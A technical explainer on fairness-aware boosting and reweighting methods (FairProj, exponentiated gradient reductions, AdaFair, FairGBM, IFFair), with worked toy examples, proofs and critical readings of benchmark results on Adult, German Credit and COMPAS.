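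AdaBoost's update is already a KL projection, so FairProj projects twice. *Overview of AdaBoost* (2023) credits this view of the update to Kivinen and Warmuth in 1999. The second projection can partly undo the first, because the latest learner's error under w may no longer be exactly one half. *Overview of AdaBoost* also describes a "totally corrective" update, which imposes the one-half condition for all previous learners at once. A designer could add the fairness constraint to those conditions and project only once. Asiaee and Aryan keep the two projections separate, so that q remains exactly the exponential weights that AdaBoost's proof requires.

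### Why the coefficient depends on q

In Columbia University's version of AdaBoost, the same distribution is used to train the weak learner and to set its coefficient. FairProj uses separate distributions for these two steps, and the proof still holds because it requires q only for setting the coefficient.

As in ordinary AdaBoost, each round multiplies the exponential loss by the factor

(1 − e)e^(−α) + e × e^α,

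where e is the error of h under q. This holds for any classifier h, however someone trained it, because the weights q are proportional to the examples' terms in the loss. The coefficient in step 5 keeps the factor below 1 whenever e is below 0.5. The fair weights affect the loss only by changing which h the learner picks.

A coefficient based on w could make the loss rise. Suppose a learner has an error of 0.20 under w but 0.45 under q. The error under w gives α = 0.693 and multiplies the loss by 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.175, an increase of 17.5%. The error under q gives α = 0.100 and a factor of 0.995, so the loss falls by 0.5%.

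### The edge transfer bound

The learner tries to get a large edge under w, while the loss depends on its edge under q. Lemma 5.2 in Asiaee and Aryan's paper connects the two. Let E be the set of examples that h gets wrong. Its error is q(E) under one set of weights and w(E) under the other. The two errors can differ by at most the total variation distance, so

q(E) − w(E) ≤ TV(w,q) ≤ √( KL(w‖q) / 2 ) = δ.

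The second step is Pinsker's inequality. Written in terms of edges, this is the edge transfer bound:

γ_q ≥ γ_w − δ.

AdaBoost's proof shows that each round multiplies the loss by at most exp(−2γ_q²). Replacing γ_q with its lower bound and multiplying over all rounds gives Theorem 5.4. If γ_w is larger than δ in every round, then

average exponential loss ≤ exp( −2 Σₜ (γ_w,t − δ_t)² ).

The same bound applies to the training error. (Asiaee and Aryan use the total loss, which adds a factor of n, the number of examples.) When the slack is wide enough that the projection changes nothing, δ is zero and the bound is AdaBoost's usual guarantee.

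With an edge of 0.2, a δ of only 0.1 shrinks the exponent to a quarter of its usual size, so the same guarantee takes four times as many rounds. The theorem also allows only small changes to the weights, at most 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 nats for a learner with an edge of 0.1 and 0.08 nats for one with an edge of 0.2.

### The cost on the toy population

With a slack of zero, the fairness cost has a simple formula. Let a and b be the total weights of A's and B's positives under q. The projection multiplies a by e^(−λ) and b by e^λ, and the two products are equal when both are √(ab). Before rescaling, the weights then add up to 2√(ab) + 1 − a − b, which is the same as 1 − (√a − √b)². The constrained average is zero, so the divergence is minus the logarithm of that total:

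KL(w‖q) = −ln( 1 − (√a − √b)² ).

In the toy population, A's positives have a weight of 0.35 and B's have 0.06. The divergence is therefore −ln(1 − (√0.35 − √0.06)²) = 0.128 nats, and δ is 0.253.

A positive slack requires only a little more work. If a − b is above s, then x = e^(−λ) solves the quadratic equation

(1 − s) a x² − s (1 − a − b) x − (1 + s) b = 0.

The table applies this to the first round, when every person still has the same weight.

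| Slack | Weight of positives (A, B) | Base rates (A, B) | KL divergence (nats) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 or more | 0.350, 0.060 | 0.50, 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.320, 0.070 | 0.47, 0.22 | 0.002 | 0.035 |
| 0.10 | 0.220, 0.120 | 0.36, 0.31 | 0.055 | 0.166 |
| 0.062 | 0.198, 0.136 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.079 | 0.199 |
| 0 | 0.165, 0.165 | 0.29, 0.38 | 0.128 | 0.253 |

The two groups have equal base rates at a slack of 0.062, and a stricter constraint gives B the higher base rate. At zero slack, the statistical rate is 0.78, lower than the 0.86 at a slack of 0.10. This happens because the constraint compares the total weight of the positives in each group. A is still the larger group after the projection, so when its positives have the same total weight as B's, they make up a smaller share of their group.

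The constraint can even create a gap between the groups' base rates. If both groups had a base rate of 0.40 and kept their 70:30 sizes, the data would already be at parity. The projection would still change the base rates to 0.30 in A and 0.50 in B, with a KL divergence of 0.034 nats.

A user could also equalise the base rates while holding the group shares at 70:30. This takes two linear constraints, so the same algorithm applies. The KL divergence would be 0.045 nats, about a third of that from balancing the positives, with a δ of 0.151.

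For a learner that can use group membership, the zero-slack projection lowers the log-odds of everyone in A by 0.88 and raises those of everyone in B by the same amount. This is like using a cut-off of 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. The cut-offs for reweighing were 0.59 and 0.26, so borderline applicants in A fare considerably worse under FairProj's constraint.

### Two rounds with zero slack

The savings-account rule is still the best single-split rule on the projected weights. Its error is 0.245 under w and 0.200 under q. Its edge is therefore 0.255 under w, and the edge transfer bound guarantees an edge of only 0.255 − 0.253 = 0.002 under q. The actual edge under q is 0.300, higher than under w.

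The bound is so loose here because it covers the worst possible learner. Within each combination of group and label, the projection multiplies everyone's weight by the same factor, so the learner's error rate in that combination is the same under q and w. The exact change in the edge is then

γ_w − γ_q = Σ ( q(c) − w(c) ) × (error rate in c),

where c runs over the four combinations. To lose as much edge as total variation allows, a learner would have to misclassify all of A's positives, who lost weight, and get everyone else right. The savings-account rule has nearly the opposite pattern, as it is wrong about 20% of A's positives and 67% of B's.

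After this round, AdaBoost's weights on the positives are 0.35 in A and 0.1125 in B, as in the earlier worked example. The second projection sets both to 0.212, with a δ of 0.184. The best single-split rule on these weights predicts repayment for everyone in B and default for everyone in A, with an error of 0.413. But its error under q is 0.5375, so FairProj stops.

The final classifier is just the savings-account rule, with the same demographic parity gap (0.37) and equal opportunity gap (0.47) as before. FairProj satisfied its constraint exactly in both rounds and changed no predictions. Ordinary AdaBoost could have continued, since some rules had an error of 0.4625 under q. FairProj could also have lowered the loss by giving the group rule a negative coefficient, but that would have counted being in A in an applicant's favour.

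### The three surrogate constraints

Asiaee and Aryan define a surrogate constraint for each of three common fairness measures. The third, equalised odds, requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same across groups. With zero slack, the surrogates have these effects on the toy population:

| Surrogate for | Weights that must match across groups | Base rates (A, B) | Group shares (A:B) | KL divergence (nats) | δ |
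|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Positives | 0.29, 0.38 | 56:44 | 0.128 | 0.253 |
| Demographic parity | Whole groups | 0.50, 0.20 | 50:50 | 0.087 | 0.209 |
| Equalised odds | Positives, and separately negatives | 0.33, 0.33 | 50:50 | 0.140 | 0.264 |

The demographic parity surrogate doesn't use the labels. It multiplies the weights of everyone in a group by the same factor, so the base rates stay at 0.5 and 0.2 and the statistical rate stays at 0.4. If a learner has group membership as an input and fits each group separately, the reweighting doesn't change its best predictions. If the learner doesn't have group membership as an input, the extra weight on B can change its predictions, but not necessarily towards equal rates.

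Only the equalised odds surrogate brings the base rates together, and its KL divergence is only 0.012 nats higher than the equal opportunity surrogate's. Asiaee and Aryan's experiments use the other two surrogates.

The paper gives three reasons why fair weights may not produce fair predictions. Each weak learner minimises its weighted error, not the difference in error rates between groups. The coefficients come from q instead of the fair weights. The final prediction is the sign of a sum over all the rounds, which no constraint on a single round controls.

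An older experiment suggests that stronger constraints on the weak learners wouldn't solve this. In *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016) constrained the learners' predictions directly by choosing, in each of 20 rounds, the stump with the smallest sum of error and demographic parity gap. They left the rest of boosting unchanged. Their method worked less well than training an ordinary ensemble and then moving the cut-off for the disadvantaged group.

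### Accuracy and equal opportunity on three datasets

Asiaee and Aryan tested FairProj on Adult and German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute, and on 5,278 Black and white defendants from COMPAS. They boosted decision stumps for up to 100 rounds, training on 80% of each dataset and testing on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They compared FairProj with AdaBoost, reweighing and exponentiated gradient, an in-processing method that directly limits the gap in a classifier's predictions.

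The last column of the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method gains over always predicting the more common label. That baseline has an accuracy of 0.761 on Adult, 0.700 on German Credit and 0.530 on COMPAS, according to the label counts in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023).

| Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap (± standard deviation) | Rounds | Points above baseline |
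|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult** | | | | |
| AdaBoost | 0.854 | 0.185 ± 0.033 | 100 | 9.3 |
| Reweighing | 0.853 | 0.115 ± 0.034 | 100 | 9.2 |
| FairProj, slack 0.25 | 0.811 | 0.043 ± 0.030 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| FairProj, slack 0.10 | 0.804 | 0.029 ± 0.014 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.761 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | – | 0 |
| **German Credit** | | | | |
| AdaBoost | 0.745 | 0.097 ± 0.049 | 100 | 4.5 |
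| Reweighing | 0.749 | 0.057 ± 0.031 | 100 | 4.9 |
| FairProj, slack 0.25 | 0.733 | 0.046 ± 0.042 | 25.7 | 3.3 |
| FairProj, slack 0.10 | 0.735 | 0.063 ± 0.047 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.700 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | – | 0 |
| **COMPAS** | | | | |
| AdaBoost | 0.669 | 0.188 ± 0.044 | 100 | 13.9 |
| Reweighing | 0.662 | 0.179 ± 0.047 | 100 | 13.2 |
| FairProj, slack 0.25 | 0.669 | 0.188 ± 0.044 | 100 | 13.9 |
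| FairProj, slack 0.10 | 0.660 | 0.169 ± 0.046 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.586 | 0.050 ± 0.038 | – | 5.6 |

FairProj's clearest success was on Adult, where a slack of 0.25 cut the equal opportunity gap from 0.185 to 0.043. It also lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, nearly half of AdaBoost's advantage over the baseline. Reweighing reduced the gap by about half as much and lost almost no accuracy.

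A crude baseline helps to judge FairProj's trade-off. Replacing a classifier's predictions with the most common label for a random share of people shrinks its gap. Fish and colleagues showed why such comparisons matter when they found that randomly flipping some predictions outperformed many earlier fairness methods on both bias and accuracy. On Adult, using the reweighed classifier for 37% of people and predicting a low income for everyone else would give the same gap as FairProj, 0.043, with an accuracy of 0.795. FairProj's accuracy was 0.811, 1.6 points higher.

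German Credit is too small to distinguish the methods. A classifier with an underlying true positive rate of 90% in both groups would still have an average measured gap of about 0.045 by chance, and FairProj's best gap is 0.046. The gap rose to 0.063 with a tighter slack, but that increase is probably also noise.

On COMPAS, FairProj with a slack of 0.25 gave the same results as AdaBoost. The starting weights of the two groups' positives differ by 0.16 if re-arrest is the positive label, or by 0.04 if it is the negative label, so they already satisfied the constraint. A slack of 0.10 narrowed the equal opportunity gap by 0.019, less than half its standard deviation across splits. Asiaee and Aryan suggest that the features that predict re-arrest may also be more closely tied to race than the features that predict income are to sex.

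They found reweighing "often competitive" on the demographic parity gap, where FairProj needed a smaller slack to make much difference. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* ran its own tests on the three datasets, using gradient boosting and 50 random splits, and also found reweighing very competitive, sometimes better than more sophisticated methods.

### The theorem's condition on Adult

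The slack has an abrupt effect on Adult.

| Slack | Mean δ | Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.000 | 100 | 0.854 |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 10.0 | 0.811 |
| 0.15 | 0.477 | 7.4 | 0.800 |

At 0.40, the constraint never binds, so FairProj is the same as AdaBoost. At 0.25, training ends after about ten rounds. Most of the change in the trade-off occurs between these two settings, which makes it hard to adjust gradually.

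Asiaee and Aryan examined one run with a slack of 0.25. The mean edge was 0.133 under w and 0.131 under q, while the mean δ was 0.326. Theorem 5.4 requires the edge under w to be above δ in every round, and these averages show that it wasn't. A δ of 0.326 corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.21 nats, six times the limit of 0.035 for an edge of 0.133. At a slack of 0.15, a stump would need a weighted error below about 2% to meet the condition.

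The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the run that was meant to validate it. Putting the averages into its formula would be misleading, because squaring 0.133 − 0.326 removes the minus sign. The formula would then multiply the loss by 0.93 per round, a faster decrease than the factor of 0.965 implied by the measured edge under q. AdaBoost's ordinary bound does apply to the measured edges, but after ten rounds it only guarantees a training error of at most about 71%.

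Asiaee and Aryan report that the edge transfer bound held in all ten rounds and that the loss fell steadily, as predicted. Neither result is much of a test, because the bound is a mathematical inequality that can't fail unless the code has a bug, and the loss falls whenever the learner has a positive edge under q, however the training weights were chosen. It is more informative that the bound allowed the edge to fall by 0.326, while the actual average drop was 0.002. On Adult, δ was a very poor guide to how much the projection hurt the weak learners.

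The 0.002 figure is probably too optimistic, though, because it covers only the rounds before training stopped and leaves out the learner that ended the run, which had no edge under q. In the toy population, the corresponding learner's edge fell by 0.125, from 0.087 under w to −0.0375 under q.

### How the projection can make AdaBoost's weights less balanced

The constraint doesn't bind in the first round on Adult at a slack of 0.25, because the total weights of high-earning men and women start only 0.167 apart. The large average δ must therefore come from later rounds, and its size implies a striking imbalance in AdaBoost's weights. Let d be the difference between the groups' weights on positives under q. For a given d, the divergence is largest when one group's positives have no weight at all, so a divergence of 0.213 nats requires d to be at least the solution of

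0.25 ln(0.25/d) + 0.75 ln( 0.75/(1 − d) ) = 0.213,

which is 0.57. In at least one round, the positives of one group, presumably men, had more than half of AdaBoost's total weight. Without the constraint, the difference stayed at or below about 0.40 for 100 rounds, since a slack of 0.40 led to no measurable projection.

The projection is the likely cause. It reduces the weight of high-earning men before the weak learner is trained, so errors on them count less in training. As the ensemble misclassifies more of these men, q gives them more weight in the next round. The projection then has to make a bigger reduction, and δ grows. Eventually the learner trained on w does no better than chance under q, and training stops. This would also explain why a fairly small change in slack has such a large effect.

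The results are consistent with FairProj narrowing the gap between men's and women's true positive rates by making predictions worse for men without making them better for women. Asiaee and Aryan publish the gap but not the two rates. If FairProj had narrowed it by finding more high-earning women, accuracy would have risen slightly unless false positives increased, but accuracy fell by 4.3 points. Missing another 21% of the high-earning men would account for that whole loss and would be more than enough to narrow the gap by the observed 14 points.

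Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2019) found in *AdaFair* that other in-processing methods achieved fairness by lowering the true positive rates of both groups. They recommend the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates on positives and negatives, which would show such a decline more clearly than accuracy does.

The experiments also can't separate the effect of the fair weights from that of stopping early. On Adult, FairProj's ensembles have about ten stumps at a slack of 0.25, while those from AdaBoost and reweighing have 100. A ten-stump AdaBoost would be less accurate than the full ensemble, and might also have a smaller gap if it found fewer high earners of either sex. Asiaee and Aryan don't report results for one, so it is unknown how much of the 4.3 points is due to fairness. Accuracy doesn't always rise with the slack either. It is 0.804 at a slack of 0.10, after 4.8 rounds, but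 0.800 at 0.15, after 7.4.

### A baseline that predicts the same label for everyone

Exponentiated gradient has an accuracy of 0.761 on Adult and 0.700 on German Credit, both with a standard deviation of 0.000. These are exactly the shares of the more common label in each dataset. If the classifier had learned anything from the features, its accuracy would vary at least slightly between splits, particularly on German Credit, where each test set has only 200 people. The method almost certainly predicted a low income for everyone on Adult and approved everyone on German Credit.

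Such a classifier has an equal opportunity gap of zero, because its true positive rate is 0 in both groups on Adult and 1 in both groups on German Credit. Its balanced error rate would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi point out that when one label is rare, a classifier can miss every case of it and still have low error and near-perfect fairness scores.

This outcome probably reflects the setup more than the method. Exponentiated gradient searches for the most accurate classifier within the permitted gap, here 0.05, and FairProj's result on Adult (an accuracy of 0.811 and a gap of 0.043) shows that much better options existed. Exponentiated gradient may have missed them because Asiaee and Aryan gave it single stumps, as they did for boosting. A single stump often predicts the same label on both sides of its split. On German Credit, for example, Le Quy and colleagues report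 that 88.3% of customers without a checking account are good risks, as are about half of those with a negative balance, so even a split on this informative feature may leave neither side with a clear majority of bad risks.

COMPAS is the only dataset on which exponentiated gradient appears to have learned something. Its accuracy of 0.586 is above the baseline of 0.530, and it cut the equal opportunity gap from AdaBoost's 0.188 to 0.050, far below any gap FairProj achieved there. It also lost 8.3 points of accuracy. Asiaee and Aryan's conclusion that exponentiated gradient gets smaller gaps but loses more accuracy is therefore supported by this dataset alone, and the result may come from a version of the method with very weak classifiers.

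## Constraining the classifier during training

FairProj applies its fairness constraint to the training weights, so the classifier's predictions may not satisfy it. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) constrains the predictions directly. Its method also reweights the examples, but it does so repeatedly. It trains a classifier, measures the gap in its predictions, adjusts the weights and trains again. The exponentiated gradient baseline in the FairProj experiments is one version of this approach.

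### A game between a learner and an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues treat training as a game. The learner picks a classifier h and wants to pay as little as possible. The auditor sets a price λₖ on each fairness constraint and wants the learner to pay as much as possible. The learner's bill is

L(h, λ) = error(h) + Σₖ λₖ × (violation of constraint k).

A Lagrange multiplier weights the penalty for violating each constraint, and the multipliers can add up to at most a fixed limit B. Demographic parity requires each group's rate of positive predictions to stay close to the overall rate. This takes two constraints per group, one against a rate that is too high and one against a rate that is too low.

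The prices turn into example weights. Let λ_A be the price on A's rate being too high minus the price on its being too low, and define λ_B in the same way. A positive prediction for a member of group a then costs an extra

δₐ = λₐ/P(a) − λ_A − λ_B.

For a person whose true label is positive, a positive prediction has a loss of δₐ and a negative one has a loss of 1, so a mistake adds 1 − δₐ to the loss. For a person whose true label is negative, a mistake adds 1 + δₐ. As long as δₐ is between −1 and 1, the learner can weight the group's positives by 1 − δₐ and its negatives by 1 + δₐ, then minimise the weighted error as usual.

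After each round, the auditor adds η times the violation of each constraint to a running score θₖ, where η is a step size, and sets the new prices to

λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)).

This rule is called exponentiated gradient. The prices grow exponentially with past violations, much as AdaBoost's weights grow with past mistakes.

### Six rounds on the toy population

Suppose the classifier can use both group membership and savings accounts, B and η are both 1, and the constraints allow no slack. The multipliers start equal and cancel, so everyone has a weight of 1 and the learner picks the savings-account rule. This rule approves 50% of A, 13% of B and 39% of everyone. A's rate is 0.110 above the overall rate and B's is 0.257 below it. The update gives λ_A = 0.043 and λ_B = −0.102, so δ_A is 0.12 and δ_B is −0.28.

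| Round | A positive | A negative | B positive | B negative | Whom the best classifier approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Account holders |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.28 | 0.72 | Account holders |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0.45 | Account holders |
| 4 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 1.81 | 0.19 | Account holders in A, everyone in B |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.46 | 0.54 | Account holders |
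| 6 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.72 | 0.28 | Account holders in A, everyone in B |

The weights are equivalent to giving each group a cut-off of (1 + δₐ)/2. People in B without an account have a 15% chance of repaying, so the learner approves them once B's cut-off falls below 0.15. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing gives B a cut-off of 0.26, which changes no predictions here. The auditor keeps raising the penalty until the predictions change.

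### Why the result is a randomised classifier

The rounds alternate because no single classifier is both fair and useful here. With these two features, a fixed rule can approve both groups at exactly the same rate only by approving everyone or no one, and the better of these is wrong about 41% of people. A mixture that uses the savings-account rule for a random 58% of applicants and the more generous rule for the other 42% approves half of each group on average, with an error rate of 27.6%. All the extra errors are in B, where about nine more people get loans they will not repay.

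The method therefore returns the whole collection of trained classifiers and picks one at random for each prediction. In the toy population, this amounts to a lottery among B's applicants without an account. Identical inputs can get different predictions, which the Alan Turing Institute's guide to the method, *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction*, lists as a drawback where decisions must be consistent. The software also has to store every intermediate model, which *FIFA* (2022) describes as less practical for very large models.

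Grid search avoids both problems. It trains one classifier for each of many settings of the multipliers, and the user chooses among them. With two groups and demographic parity, there is only one number to vary. With four groups there are three, or six for equalised odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding. The chosen classifier may also miss the target. In the toy population, the choice would be between a gap of 0.37 in favour of A and one of at least 0.50 in favour of B.

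The slack limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of infosheets on fairness methods, notes that the gap between two groups can therefore be up to twice the slack.

### The guarantee and its price

The auditor measures violations in the predictions, so the guarantee is about predictions. With high probability, the mixture's error on new cases is close to that of the best fair mixture of classifiers of the same type, and its fairness violation is close to the permitted level. For most common types of classifier, the sampling error in the violation shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so the guarantee is weakest for small groups.

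The proof assumes that the learner finds the best classifier for any set of weights, which practical methods such as decision trees do only approximately. The optimisation also adds at most 2ν to the error and at most (1 + 2ν)/B to the violation, where ν is the tolerance at which the algorithm stops. Keeping these terms to about 0.02 and 0.10 requires ν = 0.01 and B = 10, for which the worst-case bound with two groups is 26 million rounds. The algorithm checks its progress every round and can stop much earlier, but AIF360, a widely used fairness library, limits it to 50 rounds by default. If a run reaches this limit before meeting the tolerance, the bounds on error and violation are not guaranteed, although the user can still measure the gap on held-out data.

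### Boosting with group errors

Other methods build fairness into boosting itself. After each round, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi's AdaFair compares the current ensemble's error rates between groups. It then multiplies the weights of misclassified examples from the group with the higher rate by an extra factor of 1 + u, where u is the difference between the rates. After the first toy round, B's false negative rate is 0.467 higher than A's, so each of B's four false negatives gets an extra factor of 1.467. A's false positive rate is 0.117 higher than B's, so each of A's seven false positives gets an extra factor of 1.117.

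These factors break the exact link between the weights and the exponential loss that AdaBoost's proof depends on. A weaker bound still holds, at least if we ignore the confidence scores that AdaFair also uses, because the factors only increase weights and so the total weight before rescaling is still at least as large as the loss. In the toy round, this total falls to 0.854 instead of 0.800. But a weak learner with an edge of 0.1 would normally lower the total by only 2%, and a weighted average fairness cost of 0.017 is enough to cancel that reduction.

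Song and colleagues' Fair AdaBoost (2024) also uses group errors to set each weak learner's weight in the final vote. They prove an upper bound on a loss that combines error and unfairness, with a parameter that sets the balance between the two. The bound keeps the form of AdaBoost's guarantee, but the method does not let the user specify a maximum gap.

FairGBM (Cruz et al., 2022) adds constraints to gradient boosting, a relative of AdaBoost that fits each new tree to the slope of a loss function. A false negative rate has no useful slope because it stays constant until a prediction flips. FairGBM therefore uses a smooth stand-in for the rate when fitting trees and the actual rate when updating the multipliers. If the stand-in is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a multiplier on a group's false negatives acts like a larger weight on that group's positives.

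FairGBM returns a single ensemble, so people with identical features get identical predictions. But it lacks exponentiated gradient's guarantee, which covers the average over all rounds and not the final model. In the toy population, for example, the average gap approaches zero, but no single round has a gap below 0.37.

### When the right weights are enough

The reductions approach finds a fair classifier by training on weighted data, so one might ask whether a data manager could supply the final weights in advance. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, show when this works. They first derive the most accurate classifier that keeps the gap within a given limit. For demographic parity, with A as the group that has more positive predictions, it uses a separate cut-off for each group:

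c_A = ½ + t/(2P(A)) and c_B = ½ − t/(2P(B)),

where t is the smallest adjustment that meets the limit. Exact parity in the toy population requires t = 0.208, which gives cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.15. The weights in the reductions approach hover around these values.

Multiplying the weights of each group's positives by 1 − c and its negatives by c makes ordinary training produce the same classifier. A person with probability p of being positive then gets a positive prediction if p(1 − c) > (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p > c. Zeng and colleagues prove this for resampled data (pre-processing) and for a loss function weighted by the same factors (in-processing). Applying the cut-offs to a finished classifier (post-processing) also gives the same result.

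The equivalence has several conditions:

- The classifier can use group membership when it makes predictions.
- The training data are unlimited and the learner finds the best possible classifier.
- The probability of a positive label varies continuously from person to person. Otherwise the best classifier may have to make some random choices, as in the toy population.
- The fairness measure is one of a class that includes the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps.

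Another practical problem is that t depends on the classifier's predictions, so a data manager who releases weights before anyone has trained a model cannot know t. Zeng and colleagues' resampling algorithm trains a classifier, measures its gap, adjusts t and repeats. The resulting reweighted dataset is specific to a fairness measure, a limit and, with finite data, a type of classifier.

Their simulation supports the theory under favourable conditions. They drew 10,000 training examples from a distribution for which logistic regression is the right kind of model. With a target gap of zero, all three methods had an average demographic parity gap of 0.013 on test data and an accuracy of 0.722, compared with 0.727 for the theoretical optimum. With a permitted gap of 0.10, the three accuracies were 0.735, 0.736 and 0.736.

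The methods missed their targets by more on real data. When the target was again zero, a small neural network on COMPAS had an average gap of 0.030 with resampling, 0.034 with the modified loss and 0.030 with adjusted cut-offs. On Adult, the gaps were 0.008, 0.017 and 0.006.

### If the classifier cannot use the group

If the classifier cannot use group membership, Zeng and colleagues' best cut-off depends on a person's other features x:

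½ + (t/2) × [ P(A|x)/P(A) − P(B|x)/P(B) ].

The bracket is positive for features more typical of group A, so people with those features, including group B's "masked" candidates, face a higher cut-off.

Weights on group and label can still produce this classifier. If group a's positives have weight 1 − δₐ and its negatives 1 + δₐ, with δ_A = t/P(A) and δ_B = −t/P(B), then averaging over the two groups at each x gives exactly the formula above. But the relative weight of the two groups now matters. Doubling every weight in B doesn't change a flexible classifier that takes group as an input, because it fits A and B separately, but without that input the doubling shifts the predictions for anyone whose features are common in B.

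Hiding the group from the classifier can raise its error rate substantially. In the toy population, a classifier that can only use savings accounts reaches exact parity by treating account holders and everyone else alike, and the most accurate way to do that is to reject everyone. This gives an error rate of 41%, compared with 27.6% for the best mixture that can use the group. AIF360 removes the protected attribute from the features by default, so users face this harder problem unless they change the setting.

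### Tests on the same data

Agarwal and colleagues compared their reductions method with reweighing on Adult, COMPAS, a law school dataset and the Dutch census, using logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. All the classifiers could use group membership. Reweighing traded accuracy for fairness efficiently but often left a substantial gap between groups. The reductions method matched or beat it and could reach smaller gaps. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that their method, run as a grid search for equalised odds, could arrive at the same weights that reweighing chooses without looking at any predictions.

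These 2018 results are now mainly of historical interest. In the appendix to their 2023 paper, Soen and colleagues compared their boosted data with three in-processing methods: the reductions approach, FairCons, and FairGLM (a linear model with a fairness penalty). Each cell gives the statistical rate of the predictions, followed by their accuracy. The boosted data come from the exact variant with a perfectly fair start.

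| Dataset and groups | Original data | Boosted data | FairCons | Reductions | FairGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.747, 0.660 | 0.959, 0.641 | 0.997, 0.515 | 0.822, 0.664 | 0.797, 0.664 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.726, 0.660 | 0.952, 0.651 | 0.980, 0.573 | 0.874, 0.665 | 0.874, 0.667 |
| Adult, sex | 0.360, 0.803 | 0.818, 0.785 | 0.920, 0.786 | 0.814, 0.789 | 0.857, 0.787 |
| Adult, race | 0.600, 0.803 | 0.867, 0.800 | 0.806, 0.803 | 0.817, 0.803 | 0.843, 0.803 |
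| German Credit, sex | 0.903, 0.690 | 0.971, 0.712 | 0.997, 0.712 | 0.939, 0.700 | 0.936, 0.700 |
| Dutch census, sex | 0.464, 0.827 | 0.696, 0.763 | 1.000, 0.771 | 1.000, 0.818 | 1.000, 0.816 |

Neither family of methods is better overall. On COMPAS by race, the boosted data gave much fairer predictions than the reductions approach, but accuracy was 2.3 points lower. FairCons was nearly perfectly fair there, but no more accurate than always predicting the more common label. On Adult by sex, FairCons was clearly the fairest, with almost the same accuracy as the others. On Adult by race, it was the least fair of the four methods, and the boosted data gave the fairest predictions.

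The ranking also depends on the fairness measure. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, the statistical rates range from 0.814 to 0.920, but the ratios of the groups' true positive rates are all between 0.959 and 0.983.

The comparison is limited because it shows each method at a single setting, so a method that looks fairer may have given up more accuracy. The base models also differ, since FairGLM is linear while the model trained on the boosted data is a deep decision tree. The Dutch results need particular caution because all three in-processing methods have a statistical rate of exactly 1.000 in all five folds, for both sex and age. Results on held-out data are rarely that uniform, so there may be a measurement error.

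Oldfield and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, FairPrep, covers only pre-processing methods. One of these, learned fair representations, achieved perfect measured fairness on German Credit by giving all 1,000 borrowers a positive label. The published results for trained classifiers cover only reweighing, on Adult with logistic regression. Reweighing brought most of the fairness measures closer to parity across a range of cut-offs, with similar balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positives and on negatives). These results can't be used to compare pre-processing with in-processing, because no in-processing method was tested on the same data. Simson and colleagues ran broader tests and, like Soen and colleagues, found no consistent winner.

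### Weights based on influence

Reweighing gives everyone with the same group and label the same weight, although some of them may contribute much more to a gap between groups than others. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets each person's weight separately using influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one example had less weight.

Their method has four steps:

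1. Train a model on the unweighted data.
2. For each example, estimate how removing it would change the model's total loss on each group. The estimate uses the slope and curvature of the loss, so it requires no retraining.
3. Lower the weights of examples that push the two groups' losses in an unfair direction. An optimiser keeps the changes small and limits the loss of accuracy.
4. Retrain the model with the new weights.

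The calculation assumes a convex loss, which has a single lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so for networks Yang and colleagues estimate influence from the last layer only.

They tested the method on seven datasets, using logistic regression and a small neural network. This table shows the network's results on Adult and COMPAS. "Equal-cell weights" give the four combinations of group and label equal total weight, so unlike reweighing, they also change the overall base rate.

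| Data and method | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, unweighted | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.842 |
| Adult, equal-cell weights | 0.202 | 0.109 | 0.803 |
| Adult, influence weights | 0.173 | 0.142 | 0.841 |
| COMPAS, unweighted | 0.160 | 0.282 | 0.620 |
| COMPAS, equal-cell weights | 0.037 | 0.076 | 0.592 |
| COMPAS, influence weights | 0.084 | 0.118 | 0.617 |

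Influence weights narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but they left a large demographic parity gap on Adult. Equal-cell weights reduced the equalised odds gap further but lowered accuracy by three or four points. On Adult, they slightly widened the demographic parity gap, so the better choice depends on the measure.

Yang and colleagues call their method, IFFair, and all its competitors pre-processing, but the label doesn't fit some of them well. IFFair needs a trained model to set its weights, and one competitor uses max-min optimisation to find regions with high loss and raise their weights. The experiments therefore don't cleanly compare pre-processing with methods that act during training. The tables also don't report variation between runs, so the many narrow wins are hard to judge.

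### Reuse, group labels and retraining

The strongest practical argument for pre-processing is that many users can reuse one corrected dataset. Soen and colleagues add that researchers can use sets of fair distributions to certify how a model would perform on fair data.

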